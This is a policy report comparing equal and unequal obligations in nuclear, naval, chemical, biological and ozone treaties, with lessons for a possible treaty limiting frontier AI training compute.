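Comparing members with non-members can be misleading because states choose whether to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 80 have no interest in a bomb and 20 are tempted. All 80 join, as do 10 of the tempted states. Half of the tempted members and half of the tempted non-members later start a weapons programme. Five of the 90 members (5.6%) then have a programme, compared with five of the ten non-members (50%). Membership looks very effective even though it did not change any state's behaviour.

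The bias can also run the other way. The United States pressed hardest for membership where it suspected an interest in weapons. It told South Korea in 1975 that it would cancel economic and nuclear contracts if Seoul stayed out, and it pressed Saudi Arabia to join in 1988 after the Saudis bought Chinese missiles designed for nuclear warheads. Bringing in states tempted by nuclear weapons makes members look more dangerous on average, which could hide a real benefit of the treaty.

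The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In their own 2016 study, they tried to correct for selection by using states' behaviour towards other treaties to estimate how willing they were to make such commitments. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

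That is the best statistical evidence for the treaty, but it isn't conclusive. A government's general attitude to treaties may be a poor indicator of whether it wants a bomb, and statisticians have only a handful of weapons programmes and states outside the treaty to study. CSIS included the question of whether the effect can be identified at all in the subtitle of its review.

### Pressure from the superpowers

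Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give the superpowers much of the credit. They argue that a successful regime combines a cartel, in which the great powers force other states to forgo nuclear weapons, with a grand bargain, in which other states forgo them because the terms suit them. Some states will comply only under pressure, which the superpowers must cooperate to apply. But the superpowers lack the resources to coerce everyone, so most states must comply voluntarily.

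They support the theory with the history of the negotiations and a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Contrary to many statistical studies, their theory implies that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. It also offers a reason why voluntary members accept inequality. In a review for *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Hal Brands stresses their point that states must expect the great powers to stop other aspirants too, because otherwise a state that gave up the bomb might fall behind its peers.

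Taiwan in 1976 fits this account well. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations, and the American ambassador threatened to cut off nuclear, military and economic aid. Taiwan stopped the disputed work, and the Soviet Union did not offer it an alternative. The inspections and the threat both deserve credit, since the inspections provided the warning and the threat made Taiwan stop.

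Another historian in the forum, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the growing parity between the superpowers, which gave both a reason to stabilise Europe. The United States also applied pressure unevenly. When it needed Pakistan for other purposes, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". If a treaty depends on great powers to enforce it, enforcement will vary with their other interests.

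### India's complaint and its exemption

India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign, and it still has not joined. Its governments have objected for decades that the treaty discriminates between states. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon afterwards became foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India also had a security reason to refuse. It had fought a border war with China in 1962, and China's 1964 bomb test qualified it as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Signing would have permanently denied India a weapon that its rival could keep.

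India's 1974 nuclear test used American and Canadian technology and material imported for civilian purposes. The United States then organised what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. Many countries resented these rules too, because the rules seemed to take back some of the access to peaceful technology that Article IV had promised. After 1992 the group's members generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that put all their nuclear sites under inspection, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states were exempt.

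India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed the same month. Scheinman (2021) writes that the tests ended any realistic hope of persuading either country to reverse course. Ten years later, the United States urged the Suppliers Group to exempt India from its inspection rule, and the group did. India put the civilian reactors it selected under inspection and reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on tests. It kept its weapons and its military reactors, and could now buy uranium and reactors from abroad.

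An Indonesian or Brazilian official could reasonably ask why India, which had refused the bargain, now got one of its main rewards. The exemption may have made sense for the United States, which wanted India as a partner against China, and it brought some additional reactors under inspection. It also showed other governments that a state with a large enough market could wait for better terms, though no member left the NPT in protest.

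### An equal ban without the nuclear states

In 2017, 122 non-nuclear states voted at the UN for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. It bans all its parties from possessing nuclear weapons, including any nuclear-armed state that joins. *Durable institution under fire?* attributes the treaty to dissatisfaction with the five recognized nuclear states' lack of progress on disarmament.

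The prohibition treaty is good evidence of resentment, because founding a rival institution takes more effort than complaining. But its supporters stayed in the NPT, and most of them gave up little by joining the new treaty because they had already renounced nuclear weapons.

The prohibition treaty also shows a risk of uniform obligations. It applies the same ban to every member, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. An equal ban on frontier AI training could fail in the same way if dozens of countries with hardly any chips joined but the two countries that own most of the chips did not.

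### Three failed review conferences

The NPT's members last agreed on a final document at a review conference in 2010. They failed in 2015 and 2022, and again on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks among 130 states in New York. These documents require consensus, so a few governments can block them.

The president of the 2026 conference, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, never put his eight-page draft to the members because he saw no consensus. He said several sections caused difficulty, but a very important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear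 sites, which were under IAEA inspection. Many Western and other delegations wanted the document to express concern at the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

Disarmament was also in dispute. Geo News reported that the final draft no longer called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals that expired in February. Jiji Press attributed the failure to differing views on disarmament in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman instead blames a single regional issue in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), and sees the same pattern in the two earlier failures. In 2015, the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

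Goodman's explanation fits the final days of the three conferences better. None of them broke down because the non-nuclear states united against the five, so the failures are a poor measure of resentment at unequal status. Two of the failures were still partly related to it. The Middle Eastern zone was part of the deal for the 1995 extension, and in 2026 a state that the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons complained that two nuclear-armed states had bombed it.

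Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Members expressed general support for the treaty throughout the conference, and its legal duties do not depend on a final document. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found in November that members still disagreed about disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

### Has resentment weakened compliance?

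Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examines whether the five nuclear powers' failure to disarm makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. A state might build a bomb in direct response to what the nuclear powers do, or states that don't want a bomb themselves might stop helping to enforce the rules against those that do.

Critics say that governments seek nuclear weapons because of their neighbours, and that large American and Russian cuts since the Cold War have not noticeably increased support for non-proliferation. Some fear that American disarmament could instead frighten allies who rely on American protection into building their own weapons.

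Knopf replies that the neighbour is sometimes a nuclear-weapon state, as China is for India, and that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep them forever. The second reply is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test because intentions are harder to measure than warhead numbers.

Knopf considers unfairness the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. In a brief based on his article, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), he points out that the five nuclear-weapon states ask others to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, before keeping their own side of the bargain. Psychological research suggests that unfair treatment provokes strong emotional reactions, so some governments might withhold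 cooperation even when cooperating would make them safer. Knopf expects progress on disarmament to have a positive but modest effect overall, a conclusion he reached by weighing arguments rather than by running a statistical test.

Brazil is probably the best example of a state citing the treaty's inequality to refuse further obligations. In its 2008 defence strategy, it declared that it would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it has not adopted the Additional Protocol. Brazil also has a practical reason to refuse, since it has an enrichment industry and a nuclear submarine programme that it would rather not show to inspectors. Egypt has refused the protocol too and points to Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

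Most states reacted differently. By 2021, 137 had accepted the protocol, agreeing to more inspection despite the slow pace of disarmament. If resentment had a large effect on cooperation, fewer would have done so, at least without heavy pressure. Unequal duties appear to have made the treaty harder to strengthen, but there is little sign that they have caused members to leave or build weapons.

That may not hold if the great powers stop cooperating. Russia and China have agreed to help build nuclear plants in countries that have not adopted the protocol, and Russia financed a plant in Belarus, which has not adopted it either. A state that dislikes one supplier's conditions can go to another. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argued in January 2026 that rivalry among the great powers is weakening the tools that held back proliferation while giving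 other states more reason to want nuclear weapons.

### AI has no equivalent of a test explosion

The NPT's definition of its privileged class would be hard to copy in a compute treaty. A nuclear explosion is a distinct event that other countries can detect. The cut-off date had also passed by the time the NPT opened for signature, so no state could rush to qualify.

Suppose a treaty gave special rights to any country whose developers had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 January 2028. Such a run costs about $140 million, so dozens of governments could afford to qualify. Negotiators could prevent this by choosing a date in the past, but better algorithms would still let excluded countries reach the same capability with less compute, and the boundary would no longer separate countries by capability.

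The nuclear boundary has been much more stable. The IAEA still uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb, as it did in the 1970s. Inspectors can look for the same material for decades, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising what it looked for.

The peaceful half of the bargain is also harder to offer for AI. Japan and Germany could give up nuclear weapons and still build large nuclear power industries, because power stations typically run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%. The separation is imperfect, since an enrichment plant can produce both. But AI chips have no similar gap between civilian and military grades, and a frontier model is a commercial product. A country that gave up frontier training would therefore give up part of an industry as well as a possible weapon.

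An AI treaty could offer access to models and chips in return, as Belfield's proposal does with chips. Indonesia's decision suggests that such an offer can work when suppliers act together. It would work less well if American and Chinese companies competed for the same customers and one country set looser conditions.

### The exempt states would be the main danger

The NPT rests on the idea that nuclear weapons become more dangerous as more states have them. The existing arsenals could kill far more people than any new nuclear state's could, but the states that hold them have had decades to learn to control them, and a warhead does not act by itself. Preventing a tenth state from getting the bomb therefore makes the world safer even if the nine that have it keep theirs.

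The same idea applies to some AI risks. If the main fear is that many groups could use a powerful model to design a biological weapon, it would help to have fewer such models and fewer groups holding them. An exemption for two countries that guard their models well might then be tolerable.

This reasoning applies much less well to the fear that developers will lose control of a highly capable system. Loss of control is most likely in the largest training runs, which the United States and China are best placed to carry out. A treaty that stopped everyone else and let those two continue would restrain the countries least able to cause such an accident. France could be confident that Germany was not building a dangerous model and still have no protection from one built in California or Shenzhen.

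An AI treaty with an exempt class would therefore have to reverse the NPT's rule on inspection. The states allowed to train the largest models would need the closest supervision, with inspectors in their laboratories and other governments able to see the results. The five nuclear-weapon states have never accepted anything similar for their arsenals, and an American or Chinese government might be just as reluctant if its most advanced AI work were also military.

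## What happened when arms treaties fixed equal or unequal levels?

Arms treaties that fixed numbers are a closer guide to a ceiling on chips than the NPT, which set no warhead numbers for any country. The best-known treaty with unequal limits is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain and lasted until Japan left.

### Five American battleships for every three Japanese

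In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington with a surprise proposal that the leading navies stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many of their existing ones. The United States, Britain and Japan would then hold their tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Five countries signed the treaty in February 1922, with France and Italy accepting smaller shares than Japan. The treaty named the ships each navy had to scrap, and If Anyone Builds It mentions this list among the precedents for its own AI treaty.

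Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Planners in both navies believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50% larger than the defending one, according to the historian Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, which was too little for an attack. At 60%, it would be 67% larger. Because both navies shared this doctrine, there was almost no ratio that both could consider safe.

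The head of the Japanese delegation, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60% but asked for something in return, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan came away with a good deal:

- The United States promised not to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines, and Japan made a similar promise about many of its own islands. Without fortified bases nearby, an American fleet would have found it hard to fight in Japanese waters.
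- Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.
- It escaped an arms race that it could not afford. Armaments fell from 47.8% of government spending in 1920 to 28.4% in 1930, according to figures in Oh's *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (2025).
- It took its place beside Britain and the United States as one of the conference's "Big Three". Mukherjee's *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022) argues that Japan accepted greater restraint in order to keep this standing.

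Kato Tomosaburo thought the American bases mattered more than the exact ratio. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States, and he knew that only the United States could lend Japan the money it needed. His treaty was an asymmetric bargain, and in 1928 a navy committee reported that most people in the navy still thought Japan had benefited.

### How the ratio became a grievance

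The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji (no relation to the other Kato), rejected the bargain. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, he shouted in tears, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." He held that a sovereign state had a right to a navy as large as anyone's, so even 70% was a concession. He also argued that equal fleets would not mean equal power, because the United States could turn its huge industry to shipbuilding once a war began, while Japan would have to win early with the ships it already had.

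The minister overruled him but died in August 1923. By then many officers had personal reasons to dislike the treaty, because the navy had laid off staff and the Naval Academy's intake in 1922 was less than a fifth of the previous year's. Kato Kanji later commanded the main fleet and tried to make up for the missing ships with dangerous night exercises. After four warships collided in August 1927, with 120 casualties, he told his commanders to drill even harder and reminded them of the ratio.

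That summer, Japan rejected a compromise that came close to the 70% it wanted. Japanese and British delegates had drafted it at a conference in Geneva on smaller warships. It would have given Japan 65% in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, or 68.7% overall. The Japanese delegates recommended it and warned that failure would speed up the naval race, but the navy's vice-minister, Osumi Mineo, an ally of Kato Kanji, ordered them to withdraw it because it fell short of 70%.

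Osumi's refusal looks like resentment, since 1.3 percentage points can hardly have decided Japan's security, but it may also have been good bargaining. The conference failed anyway because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. In London in 1930, Japan obtained about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, while accepting 60% in heavy cruisers. A cheering crowd met the returning negotiators at Tokyo Station, but Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, tried to persuade the emperor to block the treaty. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, this dispute gave rise to the navy's claim that the government had infringed the emperor's command of the armed forces.

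### Did the ratio drive Japan out?

Japan renounced the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*, and the treaty expired two years later. In the talks on a successor, Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies. Its ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, also ruled out an equal limit combined with a promise not to build up to it, calling this a disguised continuation of the treaty's ratio.

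Matsudaira told an American negotiator that Japanese hostility to the ratio really came from the US Immigration Act of 1924, which banned Japanese immigrants and which the Japanese saw as a deliberate effort to brand them an inferior race. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this explanation as a "smoke screen". Historians are divided in a similar way.

Mukherjee argues that the Immigration Act convinced many Japanese moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal, and that it strengthened the treaty's opponents. Steven Ward, who also studies status in world politics, thinks a rising power turns against the whole international order when its claims to status seem permanently blocked, because moderates can no longer defend cooperation at home.

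Oh's main objection is about timing. Western governments rejected Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in 1919, and the United States excluded Japanese immigrants in 1924. Yet Japan accepted the inferior ratio in 1922 and signed again in London in 1930. He thinks the decisive change was the depression of 1930–31, which discredited both the civilian leaders who had defended the treaty and their policies. Navy officers and army cadets murdered the prime minister in May 1932. Three of the young officers involved came from Naval Academy classes affected by the cuts ten years earlier. Osumi, who had become navy minister, then forced out moderate admirals.

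The navy also tried to shape public opinion. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the debate after 1930 and tried from mid-1933 to regain it by arguing in its own name. The navy therefore probably caused some of the popular anger of 1934.

The capital-ship ratio was the same in 1930, when crowds cheered, as in 1934, which is strong evidence that the ratio alone did not cause Japan's exit. But Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) finds that opposition among officers grew throughout the 1920s, so the grievance was more than an excuse invented in 1934. Unequal terms gave the treaty's enemies a simple argument to use once the politicians who had accepted those terms fell from power. An equal treaty would have denied them that argument, but it might not have kept Japan in for long, since Japan had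 by then occupied Manchuria and had other reasons to want a larger fleet.

The treaty also had no schedule for raising Japan's share. Like the other agreements reviewed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, it set no conditions under which the whole treaty would end. A state that accepts a lower limit but hopes to raise it later may therefore see withdrawal as its only way to do so.

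### Germany's demand for equal rights

Japan had negotiated its ratio, but the victors of the First World War imposed Germany's limits in the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty allowed Germany an army of 100,000 and no tanks, submarines or military aircraft. It presented these limits as a first step towards general disarmament, but the victors still had much larger forces when the League of Nations' disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. Germany demanded "equality of rights", meaning that the others should disarm to its level or let it arm towards theirs.

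Germany stopped attending the World Disarmament Conference in the summer of 1932 and returned only after Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted the principle of equality that December. They required that equality come within a system providing security for all nations, a condition that mattered most to France. In October 1933, Western governments proposed that Germany spend several years under supervision before the heavily armed states began to disarm. Hitler, who had become chancellor in January, used this delay to justify withdrawing Germany from both the conference and the League of Nations.

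Historians disagree about how far the inequality of the Versailles limits motivated Hitler. A. J. P. Taylor, in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), argued that Hitler's foreign policy largely continued the aims of earlier German governments, including freedom from the Versailles restrictions. The demand for equality predated Hitler, and the German army had been secretly evading the limits since the 1920s, partly at training sites in the Soviet Union. Gerhard Weinberg, in *The Foreign Policy of Hitler's Germany* (1970), held that Hitler's aims went far beyond revising the treaty. Within days of taking office, Hitler had told his generals that he was considering conquest in the east.

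Weinberg's view fits the later evidence better. In 1935, Hitler agreed to keep the German fleet at 35% of British tonnage, a much lower ratio than the one Japan had just rejected. He evidently accepted unequal limits when it suited him, so an equal treaty in 1933 would probably not have restrained him for long.

The unequal terms of the Treaty of Versailles still weakened the will to enforce it. Many people in Britain had come to think the treaty was unfair, which made it harder for their government to threaten force when Germany openly rearmed. Governments that want to enforce an AI treaty against a powerful state would face a similar difficulty if their own voters thought its terms were unfair.

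### Equal ceilings for unlike forces

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to unequal limits and later moved to equal ones. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 2,358 on land and at sea, and the United States up to 1,710.

President Nixon's officials defended these numbers by pointing to what the agreement left out. The United States had about three times as many heavy bombers, and many of its missiles carried several warheads that could hit separate targets. It also had nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe and two allies with their own nuclear weapons.

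Senator Henry Jackson was not satisfied, because Soviet missiles were larger and so might eventually carry more warheads than American ones. Congress approved his amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that did not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union at the time, so even a leading power can object to a limit that appears lower than its rival's.

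Later agreements followed Jackson's principle. At Vladivostok in 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry missiles with multiple warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have lowered the total to 2,250. When the two governments exchanged data at the signing, their forces looked like this:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
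|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

To reach the limit of 2,250, the United States would have had to remove 33 launchers or bombers and the Soviet Union 254. American critics still called the treaty unequal, because it let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for very large missiles and allowed the United States none. Soviet negotiators had long complained that American aircraft in Europe and the British and French arsenals did not count toward the limits. The two sides also argued about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber. The United States thought it could reach American territory, while the Soviet Union insisted it was a medium-range aircraft.

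Each side could prefer a unit that made its rival look stronger, because counting launchers, warheads or the weight that missiles could carry led to different conclusions about the balance. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, but it counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Negotiators on AI would face the same problem if one state had more chips and the other had better algorithms.

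A treaty that limits some weapons also makes others more attractive to build. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May recalls Hedley Bull's warning to Cold War negotiators that the limits on battleships had encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Japan, for example, built large, fast submarines to wear down the American fleet before the main battle.

SALT II set equal ceilings, but the Senate never voted on it. President Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments largely respected its main limits until the United States exceeded them in 1986. The unequal agreement of 1972 ran for its full five years, and both governments kept observing it afterwards. These two agreements provide no evidence that equal limits last longer, though the Jackson amendment suggests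 that unequal ones may be harder to get through the Senate a second time.

### Equal bans, with and without inspectors

A ban avoids arguments about ratios because the permitted number is zero for everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans all members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

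The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The chance of getting away with it explains this violation better than unequal treatment, which cannot be the cause because the United States had accepted the same duties and had already ended its own offensive programme.

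The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also sets equal rules for all members, but it provides for inspections. Members must declare their chemical weapons and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends teams to check. More than 190 states have joined. Members have destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, although the United States finished only in 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline.

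Inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. A small hidden stock of chemical weapons, like a small cluster of chips, is hard to find. Egypt has not joined, citing Israel's nuclear weapons, so equal terms within a treaty may not satisfy a state that objects to an inequality elsewhere.

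Equality and inspection are separate choices, and past treaties have combined them in every way:

| | No inspectors | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal duties** | Biological Weapons Convention: the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale | Chemical Weapons Convention: members destroyed all declared stocks, with some violations |
| **Unequal duties** | Washington Naval Treaty: Japan gave notice and left openly | Versailles limits on Germany, with Allied inspectors until 1927: Germany evaded them |

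The outcomes depend on more than these two choices. The naval powers could do without inspectors because spies could easily count battleships. German officers had little loyalty to terms their enemies had imposed, and evaded those terms even while inspectors were in the country. But the two conventions are fairly comparable, since both impose equal bans on weapons that civilian industries could help to make. The contrast between them suggests that equal wording would do little to stop a state from training a forbidden model in a data centre that nobody could inspect.

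### An equal end through unequal stages

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 proposed a graduated obligation with an equal end point, at which no state would have atomic bombs. The United States, then the only country that had them, called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN, insisted that no state be able to use a veto to escape punishment for a violation.

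The obligations were unequal in their timing. Other countries would have had to open their territory to surveys and inspection, and forgo bombs of their own, while the United States kept its bombs until the system of control was working. The United States would also have released its technical knowledge in stages.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order a few days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The American order would have exposed Soviet mines and factories while the United States kept its monopoly and could find reasons to delay giving it up. The Soviet Union also expected to be in a minority on the new authority, where it would have no veto. Under its own proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was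 building some. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not cooperate.

Stalin might have rejected the Baruch Plan even with better stages. He had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and may have been determined to finish it whatever the terms. The Soviet objection to the stages was still reasonable. An AI agreement could reduce the risk of a similar objection by requiring something from both sides at each stage, such as registering clusters at the same time and then shutting down a share of them together.

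### What the comparative studies found

Comparing many negotiations is a useful check against choosing historical cases that suit an argument. Albin and Druckman's *Bargaining over Weapons* (2014) covers twenty arms control negotiations, ten between two parties and ten among several. It examines procedural justice, or how fairly parties treat each other in the talks, and distributive justice, or how fairly the outcome divides benefits and burdens.

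In the two-party talks, procedural justice had a strong effect on the negotiation's effectiveness, though half of the ten cases accounted for most of that effect. In the multiparty talks, procedural justice had little effect, but distributive justice, which need not mean an equal division, was associated with more substantial agreements. The samples are small, and states that already trust each other may find it easier both to bargain fairly and to reach a good agreement.

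The Washington conference shows that the way negotiations are conducted can matter even when the agreed levels are unequal. Oh quotes Japanese delegates who reported home that the Americans had made efforts "not to hurt our feelings or honor" and had been surprisingly friendly. This goodwill helped the treaty begin well but did not survive the change of leaders in Tokyo.

Fehl's *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance* (2013) traces the history of arms control institutions since 1945. She distinguishes hierarchy, where members of one institution have different recognised rights, as in the NPT, from exclusivity, where a club makes rules without the states outside it, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. She treats informal arrangements as a further kind of inequality. She finds that states repeatedly replace or supplement one form of inequality with another as power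 and ideas about legitimacy change, with no steady trend towards deeper inequality.

If this pattern continued with AI, a treaty with the same limits for everyone might coexist with an exclusive club that controlled who could buy chips. Fehl notes that clubs need more power than hierarchies to enforce their rules, and that this power can come from controlling a technology. Belfield's chip suppliers would lose that control if China became self-sufficient in chips.

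Small states may also expect the leading powers to write the rules in their own favour. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises a quantitative study by Tobias Risse, who argues that major powers shape negotiations to avoid limits on their own weapons and impose heavier ones on their rivals. He argues that smaller states with a major-power rival therefore support arms control less. A major power's support does not change much when its rival is another major power, because both the benefits and the drawbacks of an agreement increase.

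## When did different timetables and payments work in environmental treaties?

The great powers kept the better terms for themselves in the NPT and the Washington treaty. Environmental treaties, by contrast, have usually given lighter duties to poorer states, because rich countries caused most of the damage and can better afford to repair it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave poorer states extra time, and later money, to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no binding limits on poorer states' greenhouse gas emissions, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let every state choose its own target.

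### More time to reach the same end

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The original protocol required only a 50% cut, but in 1990 the parties agreed to give up CFCs completely. The final deadlines were 1996 for rich states and 2010 for developing states, with a few exceptions for essential uses.

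Under the current wording, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for the later deadline if it used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and similar substances per person per year when it joined, or at any time until 1999. Americans used more than 1 kg each in 1986. A country that took the extra ten years had to stay within 0.3 kg per person in the meantime, so one with 50 million people could use at most 15,000 tonnes a year. The gap between the deadlines grew to fourteen years because rich states later brought their own deadline forward from 2000.

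### Money before duties

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They joined after a 1990 meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, richer parties finance the Fund, and the treaty's financial mechanism must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on replacing CFCs and the new equipment saves it $500,000, the incremental cost is $1.5 million. Covering that amount should leave the factory no worse off.

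Article 5 also makes the poorer states' ability to comply depend on this money. A state that cannot meet its obligations because the funding is inadequate may notify the other parties, who then cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case at their next meeting. The non-nuclear members of the NPT had no such protection.

Developing countries also have real influence over the Fund. If the parties cannot reach consensus on its money, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The protocol therefore gives states fairly equal control even though their duties are unequal. The MIRI agreement instead sets equal limits and includes two vetoes.

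Trade rules penalised countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, though they could exempt a non-member that had proved it was complying (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Article 4*). Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules' main purpose was to maximise membership or to stop production from moving to non-members. The rules probably did both. A developing country that cared little about ozone could lose its supplies by staying out or receive money by joining, which largely removed the free-riding problem in Barrett's theory of treaties.

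### How well did it work?

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol. Its Multilateral Fund has approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 developing countries, which have completed 87% of them, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the protocol's technical panel. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

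Compliance has not been perfect. The parties adopted nine decisions under the non-compliance procedure in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The most serious known breach began around 2012, when factories in eastern China started using a banned CFC to make insulating foam. In 2018, scientists noticed that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. China then closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

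The Fund now faces a shortfall. TEAP estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November the parties agreed on $695 million, about half. Only $360 million is new money, less than in any three-year period since 1994, and the rest is left over from earlier contributions. Many delegates said the total did not meet real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The United States had argued a year earlier that the previous budget was too high, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. If the shortfall persists, Article 5 gives developing countries a legal argument for missing their targets.

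### Finer groups under the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, and agreed to cut these too. The amendment has more than two timetables:

| Group | Baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich states | 2011–13 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut from 2036 |
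| Most developing states, including China | 2020–22 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–26 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut from 2047 |

Russia and four other former Soviet states have a separate timetable, which begins with a cut of only 5%.

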